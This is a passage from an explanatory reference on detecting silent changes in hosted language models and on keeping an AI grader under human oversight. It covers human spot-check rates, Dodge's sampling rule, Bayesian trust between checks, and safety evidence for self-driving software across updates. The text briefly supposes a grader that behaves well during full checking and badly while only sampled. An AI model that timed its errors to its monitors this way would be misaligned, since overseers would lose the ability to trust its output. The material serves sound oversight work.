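The last figure for border inputs is this reference's own calculation from the other numbers. The two rates are hard to compare because the endpoints and rules differed. The endpoints in the border-input trial were also chosen to be cheap, so its rate may not apply to the leading developers' own services.

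Nobody knows how many of these alarms were correct. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. In the border-input trial, a provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of the eight changes.

The log-probability trial found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. That is reassuring, but the observation time across all of them totalled only 6.9 years. If changes occurred independently at a steady rate of 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing no alarms.

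### What a fixed version number guarantees

Many providers offer version pinning, which lets customers request a particular version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of the newest one. Pinning keeps the retailer from being moved to a new model on the day it is released, so the team has time to test it first. This protection lasts only as long as the provider keeps the old version. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its dated versions for only a few months.

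A pinned name normally identifies the weights, but the serving software, the chips and the route a request takes can change under the same name. In 2025, routing and compiler faults at Anthropic made answers worse even though the weights hadn't changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this kind of drift from the secret model substitution that Cai and colleagues studied. With drift, the provider believes it is still serving the same model, so it may have no change to announce.

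Sometimes a model's name doesn't even guarantee the same weights. On 29 January 2026, in the change that a changelog confirmed, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral 3 14B, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who missed the notice would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents may also not be the one customers get.

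Pinning is still worthwhile because it removes the largest and most predictable changes. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend it for models that propose how to recover from faults in industrial plants. They also advise engineers to log the model's identifier with every decision, replay recorded faults after every update, and accept the update if its proposals pass the plant's safety checks, even if the wording has changed. They expect broken output formats to be more common than weaker reasoning. GPT-4's code had this kind of formatting problem in 2023.

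Trusted hardware could give a firmer guarantee. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce proof of which software and weights are inside. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by about 3 per cent when the server handled 64 requests at once, and by 15 per cent when it handled one. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to offer the service.

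### A function that passed one day and failed the next

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that customers write down what a model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that falls below a set standard in any group. They tried this on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts on subjects such as passwords, data checks and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand in Claude's web interface and ran each three to five times.

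Sonnet 4 wrote a database-handling function that passed all its tests one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The output of a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, was stable on both days. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have silently changed its infrastructure.

One such event is very weak evidence of that. Chishti and colleagues themselves saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. Suppose an unchanged model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of 25 tests, and somebody runs them all once a day for two days. On average, about two of the tests will pass on the first day and fail on the second. Someone who notices one of these failures afterwards and looks for a cause will easily find a false one. The web interface makes the cause harder to identify, because it doesn't show the exact model version or let the user fix the settings.

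Repeating the test would have given much better evidence. If the function had passed 20 times out of 20 on the first day and 14 out of 20 on the second, all six failures would fall on the second day by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The team would still have to choose the test before seeing the results, or confirm the drop with new runs.

Chishti and colleagues call their study exploratory and acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. The study shows that a small team can write such tests and find differences between models, but it doesn't measure how often hosted models change silently. The paper also cites, as drift without a version change, Chen and colleagues' finding that the share of GPT-4's code that was runnable fell from 52 to 10 per cent. However, Chen and colleagues had compared two separately named versions.

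### Deciding whether a change does harm

A more sensitive detector finds more harmless changes. One of the 37 alarms in the log-probability trial came from an endpoint where the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The cause was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text, which a customer might never have noticed.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean a large loss either. Gao and colleagues found that, on programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two endpoints can be far apart because they fail in different ways.

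*RADE* (2026) suggests a measure closer to what a customer cares about. It is the share of requests for which a new version makes a different kind of decision, such as answering instead of passing the question to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only selects requests for someone to inspect. It also misses errors within the same kind of decision. For example, it would miss the retailer's assistant starting to give a returns window of 30 days instead of 14, because both versions answer the question.

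A sensitive detector can also miss harmful changes. Both cheap methods look only at the start of a reply, so they can miss a setting that cuts long answers short. They can miss intermittent faults too. When 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, a customer sending one test request an hour would have reached those servers about once every five days, too rarely to change a daily average noticeably.

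The retailer therefore needs a cheap detector as well as its own test questions. If the detector raises an alarm, the team reruns the 400 questions and compares the results with the stored ones, as it would after an upgrade. It should also rerun them every month or so even if there is no alarm, in case the detector has missed a change.

Without a reference copy, most of the preparation has to happen in January, while the validated service is still available. The team can:

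- store ten answers to each of about 25 typical prompts, along with the answers to the 400 test questions
- record log probabilities if the service returns them, or find some border inputs if it doesn't
- repeat all of this a few days later to learn how much the results vary when nothing is known to have changed
- keep January's data as a permanent baseline.

If another company hosts the same model, the team can send both services the same prompts. The answers will probably differ slightly from the start because of the services' software, so the team would look for a gap that grows after January.

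If the retailer has no data from January, it can still start a baseline now, but the new baseline will only reveal later changes. To find out whether today's service is good enough, the team has to validate it again.

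## An AI grader with fewer and fewer human checks

Revalidating the assistant requires people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one. To save their time, the retailer could have a second language model do most of the grading. Suppose the clerks and this grader judge the same few hundred answers in January and agree on nearly all of them. The grader then scores every live answer, and the clerks check a random sample of 50 grades a week. By June, they check only five a week.

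The grader can change for all the same reasons as the assistant. Its faults are harder to notice, though, because they distort the scores the team uses to look for faults.

### Upgrading the grader's model

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* kept two grading prompts fixed and changed only the model. It tested 23 models in six series from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta. Each model graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the paper compared the grades with human labels from two public test collections.

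With one prompt, UMBRELA, the model gives a passage a single grade. With the other, EXAM, a model writes questions that a relevant passage should answer, then rates how well the passage answers each one, and the ratings determine the grade. The earliest model in each series wrote the questions and later versions reused them, so only the grading changed.

The agreement figures in the table are simple averages of the two collections.

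| Update | Prompt | Exact agreement before | Exact agreement after | Correct grades lost, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | UMBRELA | 58.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | EXAM | 44.7% | 48.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | UMBRELA | 58.8% | 45.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | UMBRELA | 23.4% | 38.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 43.5% | 50.5% | 4.8% |
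| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 48.8% | 53.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | UMBRELA | 48.3% | 48.9% | 2.3% |

Across both prompts and both collections, agreement with the human labels fell from one version to the next in about a third of the comparisons, though some drops were tiny.

The paper describes the losses as shares of the old model's correct grades, but they match its accuracy figures only if they are shares of all pairs. Llama 3.1, for example, gained 21.8 per cent and lost 6.7 per cent, and the difference of 15 points matches its rise in accuracy. As shares of the old model's correct grades, the losses are much larger, at about 29 per cent for Llama 3.1 and nearly half for GPT-5 mini.

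GPT-5 mini may have become stricter or more lenient without getting much worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. The correlation between its UMBRELA grades and human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on one collection, and hardly at all on the other. A shift in strictness would still mislead the retailer, because it would change the assistant's score even though the assistant was the same.

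The detailed EXAM prompt made results less stable after small updates but reduced the damage from switching to GPT-5 mini. The researchers suggest that a small change in the model can disrupt any one of EXAM's steps, whereas the written questions keep a very different model closer to the task. This protection isn't reliable, since Qwen3's agreement under EXAM fell from about 52 per cent to 17 per cent.

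Fixed criteria worked better in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which concerns exam answers. With a rubric, cheap and expensive graders gave nearly the same scores, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation. Without one, scores rose and the graders disagreed more. Fixed criteria may have worked better here because the rubrics contained the official answer, which carried nearly all the weight, whereas EXAM's questions come from a model. The retailer could get closer to the exam-answer case by giving its grader the current returns policy along with each answer.

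The researchers also had Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnose the lost grades in its own series. In 18 per cent of the EXAM cases, it found that the new model's reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted that reasoning. A program could look for such contradictions. The diagnosis may be unreliable, though, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was partly judging its own mistakes and the researchers checked only 50 of nearly 12,000 cases by hand.

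Three repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost identical overall accuracy. Individual grades could still have changed in both directions, so some of the smaller losses, such as the 2.3 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, may be noise.

### When the provider withdraws the grader

The retailer may not be able to keep January's grader. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examine 22 model retirements at three providers. The median model lasted 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 lasted less than two years. Even if a company keeps its records for longer than that, it can't rerun a withdrawn model with one fact changed to see whether the decision would have been different.

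Groq, which hosts open models, recommends a replacement for each model it withdraws. Ku and Siddiqui compared two such pairs on 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. GPT-OSS 120B reversed 19 of the 50 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B (38 per cent, 95 per cent interval 26 to 52). All but one of the reversals changed an approval to a decline. GPT-OSS 20B reversed 32 of the decisions by Llama 3.1 8B, but the older model had approved 49 of the 50 cases, so it hardly worked as a grader.

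Chance explains little of this, because three repeated runs rarely gave different decisions. The settings may explain more, since the Llama models had a limit of 120 tokens, while the GPT-OSS models had a limit of 900 and a setting for reasoning effort. Ku and Siddiqui also chose these comparisons after the answers existed. Their figures count changed decisions but don't establish which model was right. They are a good reason to validate a recommended replacement, though they are a poor estimate of how often replacements cause trouble.

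Before a withdrawal, the retailer can have the old and new graders score the same answers and ask the clerks to settle the disagreements. The clerks should also read some answers the graders agree on, since both could be wrong.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the clerks check n randomly chosen grades and find no errors. If the grader's true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance:

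(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 1 per cent for 300 clean checks and about 6 per cent for 50. For five, the exact bound is 45 per cent, so a clean week in June does not rule out a grader that is wrong almost half the time.

Ku and Siddiqui make a similar point about repeated runs. By their slightly different method, 30 runs without a changed decision leave an upper bound of about 11 per cent on the rate of changed decisions. Getting that bound below 2.4 per cent would take 157 runs without a change.

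The clerk could pool five checks a week over ten weeks to get 50, but this assumes the grader didn't change during that time, which is part of what the checks are meant to test. The bound also requires a random sample and clerks who can recognise a wrong grade.

Fewer checks also let more errors through before anyone notices. If the clerks check each grade with probability f, the number of wrong grades up to and including the first one they catch averages

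f + 2f(1 − f) + 3f(1 − f)² + … = 1/f

| Share of grades checked | Average wrong grades up to the first catch | Number needed for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

If the grader scores 10,000 answers a month and a new fault spoils 1 per cent of its grades, it gives 100 wrong grades a month. Clerks checking 10 per cent of all grades would catch a wrong one after about three days on average, while checking 1 per cent would take about a month. If the clerks recognise only 80 per cent of the wrong grades they read, the average number given by the time one is caught rises from 10 to 12.5 when they check 10 per cent of grades, and from 100 to 125 when they check 1 per cent.

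### Dodge's rule for relaxing and restoring checks

A team can let the results decide how much it checks. Harold Dodge published a rule for this in 1943, for factories that make a continuous stream of items. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives it in two steps:

1. Inspectors check every item until they have found i good ones in a row.
2. They then check only a random fraction f. As soon as they find a bad item, they return to checking everything.

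For the retailer, an item is a grade, and the clerks correct each wrong one they find. If the grader is wrong with a constant probability p, the average share of grades checked is

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The next table applies this formula with i = 50 and f = 10 per cent.

| Grader's error rate | Share of grades checked | Wrong grades remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
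| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The share of grades still wrong after checking never averages more than about 2.2 per cent, because the clerks check more as the grader gets worse. This guarantee depends on having enough clerks. If the grader got 10 per cent of grades wrong, they would have to check about 9,600 of the 10,000 grades a month. A retailer whose only clerk checks five grades a week would have to stop using the grader instead.

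Dodge assumed that the process was in control, in the statistical sense. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this to mean that every item has the same chance of being bad and no item's quality affects another's. An AI grader can easily break both conditions. A provider can replace the model overnight, which can change the error rate, and one misunderstood policy can spoil every grade on the same subject.

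Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the rule still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but with the retailer's numbers the limit rises from 2.2 to 15 per cent. The worst case is a grader that is always right during full checking and always wrong during sampling. The clerks would check 50 good grades, then let through nine bad ones on average before catching the tenth, so nine of every 60 grades would be wrong and uncorrected.

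That would take an adversary who knew when the clerks were sampling. A sudden jump in the error rate is more realistic, and Dodge suggested choosing f with such jumps in mind. If the error rate jumps to 10 per cent, clerks who check a tenth of the grades have a 95 per cent chance of catching an error within about 300 grades. If they check one in 100, it takes about 3,000 grades to reach the same chance.

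The rule also suits factories better than graders because good factories make few bad items. A sound grader that is wrong 5 per cent of the time has only an 8 per cent chance of getting any particular 50 grades in a row right, so the clerks would check 59 per cent of its work. Hryniewicz describes a later version, by Dodge and Torrey, that returns to full checking only if a second bad item appears soon after the first. The retailer could use that version, or count only serious mistakes such as passing a wrong refund amount.

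### How trust falls between checks

None of these bounds gives the probability that the grader still works today. To calculate that, the retailer needs to estimate how often the grader breaks and how well a check separates a sound grader from a broken one. In the following illustration, a grader is sound if it still meets the standard it met in January, and trust is the probability that it is sound. The numbers are invented:

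- The retailer starts with 98 per cent trust.
- Silent breaks occur at a constant rate of 0.05 a month, and a broken grader stays broken until a check fails.
- A check catches 80 per cent of broken graders and wrongly fails 5 per cent of sound ones.

At a constant rate, the chance of no break in t months is e^(−0.05t), which is 0.741 for six months. Trust after six months without a check is therefore

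0.98 × 0.741 ≈ 0.73

If the grader then passes a check, Bayes' rule gives the new level of trust. It compares the two ways the pass could have happened. The chance that the grader is sound and passes is 0.726 × 0.95 = 0.690. The chance that it is broken and passes anyway is 0.274 × 0.20 = 0.055. Trust after the pass is the first as a share of both:

0.690 / (0.690 + 0.055) ≈ 0.93

A failed check would have reduced trust to 14 per cent.

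After many passes, trust settles into a cycle in which each pass restores exactly what the wait before it took away. Let T be trust just after a pass and s the chance of no break before the next check. Trust falls to Ts during the wait, and Bayes' rule has to bring it back to T:

T = 0.95Ts / (0.95Ts + 0.20(1 − Ts))

Solving this gives T = (0.95s − 0.20) / 0.75s. For monthly checks, s is 0.951 and T is 0.986. For half-yearly checks, s is 0.741 and T is 0.907.

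| Checks, if all have passed | Trust just before a check | Trust just after a pass | Trust if the next check fails | False alarms a year from a sound grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 94% | 99% | 49% | 0.6 |
| Quarterly | 82% | 96% | 23% | 0.2 |
| Half-yearly | 67% | 91% | 11% | 0.1 |

With monthly testing, a failed check is about as likely to be a false alarm as a sign that the grader has really broken, so the clerks should check a fresh sample before replacing it.

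The retailer also learns less from each check as the number of grades in it falls. Suppose a sound grader is wrong on 5 per cent of answers and a broken one on 15 per cent. The table shows the effect a single check can have after six months without one, when trust is 73 per cent.

| Grades in the check | Errors needed to fail it | Broken graders caught | Sound graders failed | Trust after a pass |
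|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 56% | 23% | 82% |
| 20 | 3 | 60% | 8% | 86% |
| 50 | 6 | 78% | 4% | 92% |
| 100 | 10 | 94% | 3% | 98% |

A check of 50 grades performs about as well as the one in the illustration. If the retailer runs fewer checks and also makes each one smaller, both changes reduce how much it can trust the grader.

### Breaks that the routine check can't detect

So far, every break has had the same chance of being caught at each check. But if the clerks use the same 50 test answers every month, a break that those answers don't reveal in March will still be hidden in April.

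Now suppose one break in five is completely invisible to the routine check. Invisible breaks then occur at a rate of 0.01 a month, and the chance that at least one has happened after a year is

1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 0.11

The chance that the grader has an invisible break stays at 11 per cent however many checks it passes. A grader with only an invisible break passes 95 per cent of the time, the same as a sound one, so Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each by the same number and their ratio doesn't change. The chance rises to 21 per cent after two years.

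After 12 monthly passes, overall trust is about 88 per cent. Daily checks could raise this only to 89 per cent, because most of the remaining risk comes from breaks that routine checks can't detect. Daily checking would also produce about 18 false alarms a year with a sound grader. A single independent cross-check that catches 80 per cent of breaks of both kinds would raise trust from 88 to 97 per cent if the grader passed. Frequency matters more when routine checks are rare. In the first calculation, moving from half-yearly to monthly checks raised the low point from 67 to 94 per cent.

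Using a model from another company may not make a check independent. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), AI models graded proofs from a mathematics olympiad using a marking scheme and a verified solution. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 both consistently overrated the proofs, so their agreement would have been misleading. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's models. These graders are now old, and the *Rubric* study of 2026 found no such favouritism when graders had a fixed rubric. But a mistake in a shared rubric, such as the retailer's wrong warranty period, affects every grader that uses it.

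Organisational ties can matter too. Ku and Siddiqui propose counting a check as independent only if the checker is outside the control of whoever made the decision and a signed record shows that the checker took part. This protects against a conflict of interest, but not against mistakes in a source that the checker and the decision-maker both rely on.

The retailer's clerks could make their check more independent with little extra work by judging each answer against the contract before they see the grader's verdict, and by choosing new answers each time.

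### Where the break rate comes from

The rate of 0.05 breaks a month was an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Suppose a company has monitored similar graders for a total of 60 months and found three breaks. Its best estimate is 0.05 a month, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.15. After six unchecked months, trust would be 92 per cent at the lowest of these rates and 41 per cent at the highest. A team that has seen no breaks in 12 months can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.25 a month, by the same 3/n rule as before.

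Public data give only a rough guide to the assumed rate. In the trial of log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.9 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or 0.075 per month. That would match the assumed rate if two-thirds of the changes damaged the grader, but nobody has measured that share, and many of the changes may be harmless.

The retirements listed by Ku and Siddiqui give a similar rate for a different event. The 22 models lasted 18.7 months on average, or 0.053 retirements per model per month. Providers usually announce retirements, so these aren't silent breaks. The list also leaves out models still running, which makes lifetimes look shorter than they are.

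These lifetimes also suggest that the retirement rate isn't constant. None of the 22 models was retired in its first 3.9 months. At a constant rate of 0.053 a month, about four should have been, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 per cent. New models are apparently less likely to be retired than old ones, so the risk probably grows as a team's grader ages.

When the retailer knows about a change, it makes more sense to reduce trust on the day it happens than to spread the risk evenly over the year. In the relevance study, agreement fell in about a third of the comparisons between successive versions. If one upgrade in three broke the retailer's grader, trust of 94 per cent would fall to 63 per cent on the day of the upgrade. Passing the usual monthly check would raise it to only 89 per cent, so an upgrade calls for a larger check. The constant rate then has to cover only unannounced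 changes.

Another weakness of an estimate based on past failures is that it counts only the breaks somebody found. The retailer can't estimate the rate of invisible breaks from its routine checks. It needs a record of independent checks, or tests in which somebody plants different kinds of faults and counts how many the routine check misses.

### Correcting the grader's average with a few human labels

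The grader's scores can be useful even if they are somewhat wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. The method doesn't assume that the machine is accurate, because the human labels show how far off it is.

In an invented month, the grader passes 92 per cent of 10,000 answers. The clerks grade a random 200 of the same answers and pass 174 of them (87 per cent), while the grader passes 186 (93 per cent). On this sample, the grader is too generous by six percentage points. The corrected estimate for the month is

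92 − 6 = 86 per cent

Almost all the uncertainty comes from the correction. Suppose the clerks and the grader disagree on 16 of the 200 answers, with 14 passed only by the grader and two only by the clerks. The standard error, using the same paired calculation as for model upgrades, is √((16/200 − 0.06²)/200), or about 2 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 82 to 90 per cent, a little narrower than the 82 to 92 per cent that the clerks' 200 labels alone would give. Without the clerks' labels, the retailer would report 92 per cent.

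How much the grader helps depends on how closely its scores follow the human ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combined data are worth:

human labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels / all graded outputs))

ρ² is the square of the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. With 50 human labels for 1,000 graded outputs, the combined data are as informative as 62 human labels if ρ² is 0.2, 81 if it is 0.4 and 116 if it is 0.6. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a grader not worth using if its ρ² is below about 0.2. By that standard, Gemini 3.8 Flash was borderline with the UMBRELA prompt on the 2019 relevance data (0.35) and too weak with EXAM (0.10).

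An AI grader that agrees closely with people still needs a correction. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, biased graders produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was close to perfect. A consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one version can look like a significant difference.

In one of Arawjo's examples, which uses synthetic data, the developer of an app for practising job interviews tried a plainer style for its written feedback. The plain style made the feedback shorter, but the grader favoured long feedback, so its scores showed no difference between the old and new versions over 60 items. The grader's agreement with human labels was high, at 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correcting the scores with 15 human-labelled items per version put the new style ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of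 1.5.

The retailer can't save work by using January's correction in June. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a correction based on two error rates, which teams may be tempted to measure once and reuse. If the grader passes a share a of good answers and a share b of bad ones, and passes a share r overall, the corrected share of good answers is

(r − b) / (a − b)

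Suppose in January the grader passes 95 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones. In June the new assistant writes more convincing bad answers, and the grader passes 60 per cent of them.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really good | 90% | 86% |
| Answers the grader passes | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| Estimate with January's error rates | 90% | 92.5% |

The assistant is four points worse, but the corrected scores show a gain of 2.5 points. This error is larger than the one in the raw scores because the formula divides the misleading difference by a − b, which is 0.65.

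Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, when AI graders compared two models on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology, one grader's a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, which is barely better than guessing. Fiedler recommends measuring a − b separately for each model before reusing a correction. Prediction-powered inference with fresh labels for each model was much more stable in his simulations.

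A small sample of human grades can therefore support many AI grades, but the sample has to be random, recent and separate from any answers the team used to tune the grader. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels for each version and advises at least 30. At five labels a week, the retailer's clerk needs six weeks to collect 30, and has to start again whenever the assistant or the grader changes.

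## Self-driving software: what safe miles say about the next version

The retailer's clerk can learn something from 50 graded answers because wrong grades are fairly common. Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet of self-driving cars can cover millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. By the time the fleet has driven enough miles to show whether it is safer than they are, its software will have changed many times.

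### The cost of starting afresh

In 2013, there were about 1.09 fatalities for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Suppose a self-driving car's risk is the same on every mile and independent of what happened on the others. The calculation used for a clean sample of the grader's work then gives the number of miles without a fatality, n, that the developer needs to be 95 per cent confident that the car's rate is no higher than this:

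(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published this result in 2016. Strigini (2021) notes that the mileage would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

A car twice as safe as the average human driver could easily fail this test. By this reference's own calculation, it would have a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a fatality. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

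Aviation has had this problem for decades. Regulators want a catastrophic failure to be no more likely than one in a billion per flight hour, which no affordable amount of testing can show. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that the developer followed good practice, instead of asking for statistical proof that software meets this target. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent evidence, including statistical tests, but usually for systems with less extreme targets.

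### What an update does to the old miles

Strictly speaking, the 275 million miles have to come from one version of the software. A fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and gets an update every six weeks would drive 15 million miles on each version. If there are no fatalities in those miles, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the fatality rate is below about 20 per 100 million miles, which is 18 times the human rate.

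The developer could instead add up the miles from all versions as if nothing had changed. The newsletter article *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update, equipment change or expansion into a new area can make past data a worse guide to the future. If an update contains a serious fault, the fleet's total will look just as good the day after its release.

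Both approaches are too crude. Most of the code is usually the same after an update, so the old miles must provide some evidence about the new version, but how much depends on how the two versions compare. The developer has to judge that and combine the judgement with the driving record.

### Using only beliefs that can be defended

Bayesian statistics is the standard way to combine judgement with data. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few people can justify a complete prior for a new car, and a mathematically convenient one may contain assumptions that nobody has examined.

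Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asks for less:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver.
2. The method considers every prior that fits those beliefs.
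3. It updates all of them with the observed miles and reports the least favourable result.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, a demanding engineering goal. The claim to be supported is that the rate is at most b, which is a looser limit. After n miles without a failure, the lowest confidence in that claim is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ)

The least favourable prior assumes that a safe car only just meets the goal and an unsafe one only just misses the limit. This makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart by driving.

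Bishop and colleagues cite a published example in which b is the human fatality rate, ε is a hundredth of it and θ is 90 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent confidence that the car is safe then takes 69 million miles without a fatality. The odds that it is safe have to rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so n = ln(19/9) / (b − ε), or 0.747 / 0.0000000108. The other rows in the table apply the same formula to different starting points.

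| Confidence before driving that the car is 100 times safer than a human | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

An assessor who starts at 50 per cent still needs almost all of the original 275 million miles, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs far more than that. Nearly all the reduction in miles comes from evidence gathered before the car reaches the road, such as simulations and track tests, so that evidence has to be good. Bishop and colleagues point out that expensive, carefully checked systems have had glaring faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

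### How far a safe record extends

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini also consider a more modest claim, which is that a system will get through a certain period without a mishap. Their simplest theorem applies to a machine with a limited job, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, which might have no dangerous design faults at all. It assumes that:

- the assessor can defend a probability P that the system has no such faults
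- each trip, or other unit of use, has the same independent chance of a mishap
- neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

If a faulty system has a chance q of a mishap on each trip, the probability of F more safe trips after N safe ones is

(P + (1 − P) × average of (1 − q)ᴺ⁺ᶠ) / (P + (1 − P) × average of (1 − q)ᴺ)

The averages depend on how likely the assessor thinks each value of q is. The theorem avoids this dependence by using whichever values give the lowest answer. That answer depends only on P and on how long the future period is compared with the past one.

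In the paper's example, P is 90 per cent and the future period is five times as long as the past one. The system has at least a 94 per cent chance of completing the future period without a mishap. By this reference's own calculation, the least favourable faulty system has a 69 per cent chance of avoiding a mishap in the past period and a 16 per cent chance in the future one. A more dangerous system would probably have had a mishap already, and a safer one would be more likely to avoid one in the future period too.

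The next table, based on the paper's figures, gives the value of P needed for each level of confidence.

| Future use, as a multiple of past use | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor needs much less initial confidence to justify a short extension than a long one, which supports the common practice of expanding a fleet in stages. When the claim covers 100 times as much future use, the safe record adds almost nothing to the assessor's initial confidence.

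A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time, so an allowance of five times the use to date lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the fleet has already been running. In one of the paper's examples, a developer tests five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. The period covered with 95 per cent confidence drops to 10 months before it starts growing again. If the developer adds only three a month for the first year, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

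For early tests of ordinary self-driving cars, Bishop and colleagues rely on a claim that the accident rate is very low, because nobody can plausibly claim that the software has no faults. If an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres, an accident-free record supports three times as much further driving with about 90 per cent confidence. One car that drives for a month without an accident would justify running three cars for the next month. This works only while the total distance is short. A single accident removes all confidence, which is reasonable at the start, but even an acceptably safe car will eventually have accidents, and the method can't yet handle them.

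### Carrying evidence across an update

An update breaks the third assumption. Bishop and colleagues suggest that if a developer can convincingly show that a change doesn't reduce safety, it can count the old version's record as the new version's. Any error would then be on the side of caution.

In practice, the developer can only be fairly confident that a change does no harm. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation before the change* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where the assessor has a record of safe driving from before the change and some confidence that the change was an improvement. A 2024 paper by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini adds the possibility that the software has no faults. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle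 Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), the 2024 paper shows that earlier driving can strengthen a safety claim when there is little data from after the change.

A simplified calculation, which is not the theorem from either paper, illustrates how much the old miles can contribute. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the old version is 100 times safer than a human driver, and 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old. In the worst case, the update is harmful only if the old version was safe, so the two 10 per cent risks add up and the assessor can be only 80 per cent confident that the new version is at least as safe as a human.

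The old version then drives 69 million miles without a fatality. Confidence in the old version rises from 90 to 95 per cent, which means that its odds of being unsafe have been multiplied by 9/19. Confidence in the new version rises to

0.80 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 9/19) ≈ 84 per cent

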